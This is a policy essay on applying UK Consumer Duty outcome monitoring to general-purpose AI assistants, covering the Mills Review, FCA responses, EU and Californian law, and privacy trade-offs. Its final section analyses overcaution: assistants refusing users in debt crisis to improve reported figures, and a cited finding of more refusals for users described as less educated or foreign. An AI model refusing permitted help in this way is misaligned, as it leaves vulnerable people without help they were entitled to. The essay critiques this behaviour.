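A GAP insurance policy has one purpose, so an insurer can check whether the policy serves it. People use AI assistants for thousands of purposes, and nobody can define a good outcome for each. A general duty to deliver good outcomes would cover both help with love poems and advice on insulin doses, and could give a company or regulator a say over parts of people's lives that are none of its business.

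Lawmakers could limit the duty to a few uses where mistakes can do serious harm and people largely agree on what a good result is. These could include deciding whether a symptom is urgent, managing debt and claiming welfare benefits. Some providers have already built products for particular purposes or users, such as OpenAI's health feature and its version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

A provider could avoid such a duty by making its product general-purpose. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA believes tools built specifically for financial advice would probably fall within its remit, while general-purpose chatbots do not. Two products could therefore give the same advice under different rules.

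A threshold based on actual use would be harder to avoid. Suppose an assistant has 10 million UK users, and 3% of them ask about debt in a given month. The provider is then advising 300,000 people on debt, however it describes the product. The provider could estimate this number by having a model sort a sample of conversations by topic, as Anthropic already does in its research. The sorting would miss some people, such as a woman who asks for cheap recipes because she can't pay her rent. A duty limited to a few uses would also not cover harms that build up over ordinary conversations, such as loneliness.

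### Who could demand the figures and order compensation

The FCA can demand information from a financial firm, restrict its business and make it compensate groups of customers. The Financial Ombudsman Service can order compensation in individual cases. No UK body has the same combination of powers over general-purpose assistants. Mills notes that general consumer law may provide redress in some cases, but cites doubts about how well it works for AI.

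Responsibility is also harder to establish when several companies are involved. Which? gives the example of section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act, which allows shoppers to claim against their credit card company when a seller lets them down. If an AI agent makes the purchase, the card company might argue that the agent has broken the link between lender, shopper and seller that the law requires. A bank might also refuse to reimburse a customer who lost money to fraud, on the grounds that trusting certain agents is grossly negligent.

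Individual complaints are a poor way to deal with differences between groups. In a case like the investment study by Choukhmane and colleagues, a woman who complained about the advice she received would probably lose, because the advice would look reasonable on its own. Someone with access to many conversations would have to order a remedy for the whole group. Complaints about individual bad advice may be easier to prove than they were for payment protection insurance, since chats leave a written record, unlike most conversations in a bank branch.

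Lawmakers could give independent researchers access to providers' data before deciding who should order compensation. This would expose problems sooner, but may not be enough to stop them. Citizens Advice and the FSA both identified problems with payment protection insurance years before the selling stopped.

The monitoring part of the Consumer Duty could therefore work for a few high-stakes uses of assistants, especially if an independent panel collected the outcome data. The parts that require a firm to make changes and compensate people would need a body with the power to enforce them.

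### The Mills Review and the FCA's response

The Mills Review, published on 6 July 2026, is the main official study of how UK conduct rules apply to AI assistants. It drew on 140 written submissions and an April survey of more than 5,000 people with bank accounts. About 26% of UK adults surveyed said they trusted general-purpose assistants for financial advice. The survey also described someone getting investment suggestions from such an assistant, and according to EconoTimes, only 40% of respondents correctly said that there would be no formal route to redress. Some of the other 60% may have been unsure rather than expecting compensation.

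General-purpose assistants can influence financial decisions without clearly carrying out an activity that the FCA regulates. Mills assessed how well the rules would cope as people hand over more of the work to AI:

| What the person does | Consumer Duty | Boundary of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI as a tool | Works well | Works well |
| Works alongside AI | Works well | More complicated |
| Decides after AI recommends | Works well | Under emerging pressure |
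| Approves what AI has prepared | More complicated | Under pressure |
| Monitors AI that acts alone | Under pressure | May no longer fit |

These are the review's judgements, not measurements. They suggest the boundary comes under pressure as soon as AI makes personal recommendations, which assistants already do. The Duty still works at that stage for the firms it covers.

Mills recommended that the FCA consider a review, within three to six months, of general-purpose models outside the boundary. The review would examine how people use these models for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and whether the models cause harm. The FCA could then change its guidance, leave things as they are, or ask the government to move the boundary, which the FCA can't do alone because the Treasury defines it.

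Mills recommended asking for more powers in the longer term, including direct use of the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury apply rules to a specific activity without requiring a company to become fully authorised. That would suit a duty limited to a few high-stakes uses. Financial firms also have a commercial interest in the result. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, a policy adviser at the trade body PIMFA welcomed the attention to the regulatory boundary, partly because it could help maintain a level playing field.

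The FCA has so far preferred to explain the existing boundary. Its chief data, information and intelligence officer responded to the recommendations in a speech on 19 October, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). She said the FCA was incorporating six of the seven into current work, but that its answer was "not simply to expand our remit" (quoted in Professional Adviser, *FCA*, 2026). She asked AI providers to use clear and consistent disclaimers but set no deadline. Three days later, the FCA's head of consumer investments said that it would not advocate legislative change on AI (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). An early request for the new powers is therefore unlikely.

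A disclaimer could correct a common misunderstanding. EconoTimes reports that in a July survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who invested or were considering it, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. But users may not read the disclaimer, so the FCA could repeat the redress question after providers add one and see whether more than 40% answer correctly. Even if more did, they would know only that they couldn't get compensation.

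In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the UK's "wait-and-see" approach and asked for comprehensive guidance on firms' use of AI by the end of the year, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), first published in October and updated on 1 December, gives examples of good and poor practice, including the testing of results across customer groups, but adds no new requirements. In late November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, but only for agents in financial services.

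### What current law requires providers to measure

Laws in the EU and California already require some AI providers to monitor risks or report figures. But unlike the Consumer Duty for financial firms, none of the duties below requires the provider of a general-purpose assistant to compare outcomes between groups of users.

| Law | What the provider must measure | By group? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
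| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Performance after release and continued compliance with the Act | No general duty to compare users' outcomes | Lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to delay the duties for stand-alone systems until December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Large-scale risks and serious incidents | No | Since August 2025 |
| EU Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines | Risks to users and society, at least once a year | Must consider discrimination and risks to children, but no set comparison | Four months after the European Commission designates a service |
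| California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 | Number of times the operator referred users to crisis services | No | Law in force since January 2026; annual reports begin in July 2027 |

The EU AI Act's monitoring duty applies to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. Providers must collect data on the system's performance throughout its life. Where appropriate, their instructions must also describe how well it works for particular groups. A general-purpose assistant usually isn't classed as high-risk because the classification depends largely on the system's intended purpose. A bank that adapted one to assess people's loan applications could bring it within the rules.

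The Act has separate rules for makers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess large-scale risks and report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. A report of one death can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't show how common the harm is or which users face the greatest risk. Slightly worse investment advice for women would probably never count as a serious incident.

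The Digital Services Act comes closer to population-level monitoring. The largest services must assess their effects on users' physical and mental wellbeing, reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. Approved researchers can also request data that the services haven't published. These duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them.

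OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025. In early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. Designating the search feature might not cover every other use of ChatGPT. An assistant built into an already designated service can come under the Act sooner. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether the social network X had properly assessed the risks of adding the assistant Grok.

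California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. That could include some general-purpose assistants, although the law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and must describe it in their annual reports. People injured by a violation can sue for damages, a route to redress that the FCA can't offer users of general-purpose assistants.

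The number of crisis referrals is a weak measure of what happens to users, because a company that detects fewer people at risk will report fewer referrals and may look safer. The count also doesn't show whether anyone contacted the crisis service, or whether the company missed more people in one language than another.

### More surveillance of users

A duty to compare groups would give providers a reason to collect information about users' health, ethnicity or income, and to keep conversations longer. Hackers could steal those records, courts could demand them, and the provider might want to use them for advertising.

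Which? supports monitoring consumer outcomes but warns that if most customers accept tracking, a firm might infer that those who refuse are vulnerable and treat them worse. An AI provider could do something similar to users who disclose little. OpenAI already puts people in the teen version of ChatGPT when it is unsure of their age.

Firms that avoid all inference may also miss vulnerable people, because someone in a mental health crisis or cognitive decline may not recognise that they are vulnerable, or may be too embarrassed to tell a firm. Which? therefore suggests that the FCA should eventually expect firms to use AI to help identify them, if the tools prove reliable. It warns that some tools lack a sound scientific basis or misread people from different cultures, and that staff may stop using their own judgement.

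Monitoring can also discourage people from asking for help. Suppose a million people ask an assistant sensitive health questions each year, and monitoring prevents serious harm to 500 of them, but 2%, or 20,000 people, stop asking because they fear being watched. If more than one in 40 of those 20,000 comes to similar harm as a result, monitoring causes more harm than it prevents.

A provider can estimate how groups fare without profiling every user. An independent panel could ask its members about their health or income and give the provider only group totals. The law could also forbid providers from using monitoring data for advertising or pricing. Under these limits, the provider would know the rate of harm but not who was at risk. That would make it harder to help a particular person in danger, so crisis detection would need separate rules.

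### Turning risky users away

A provider can improve its figures by refusing to help people who are likely to have bad outcomes. Suppose 10,000 people ask an assistant about money, and 1,000 of them are in a debt crisis. The assistant lowers the rate of bad outcomes in that group from 50% to 40%. The other 9,000 have a 10% rate:

| | Assistant helps everyone | Assistant refuses people in a debt crisis |
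|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes among people it helps | 1,300 of 10,000 (13%) | 900 of 9,000 (10%) |
| Bad outcomes among people it refuses | None refused | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Total bad outcomes | 1,300 | 1,400 |

The provider's reported rate falls from 13% to 10%, even though 100 more people have a bad outcome. A refusal also looks safe to a grader who assesses only the reply. Unequal refusals are a known problem. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus refused more often when they described users to it as less educated and foreign.

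The Consumer Duty is a poor model for dealing with refusals by AI assistants because it lets a firm choose its intended customers, within equality law. A bank that doesn't lend to people in financial difficulty may be sparing them more debt, but an assistant that refuses to explain their options leaves them worse informed. People refused by an assistant may also have no other source of help. Mills reports that only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice.

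Restrictions can still be right for some users. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters, which may have protected teenagers who were becoming dependent on them. To find out whether a restriction helps, a regulator would have to count everyone who asked for the service, including those the provider turned away. An independent panel could then follow people who lost access and compare them with similar people who kept it.
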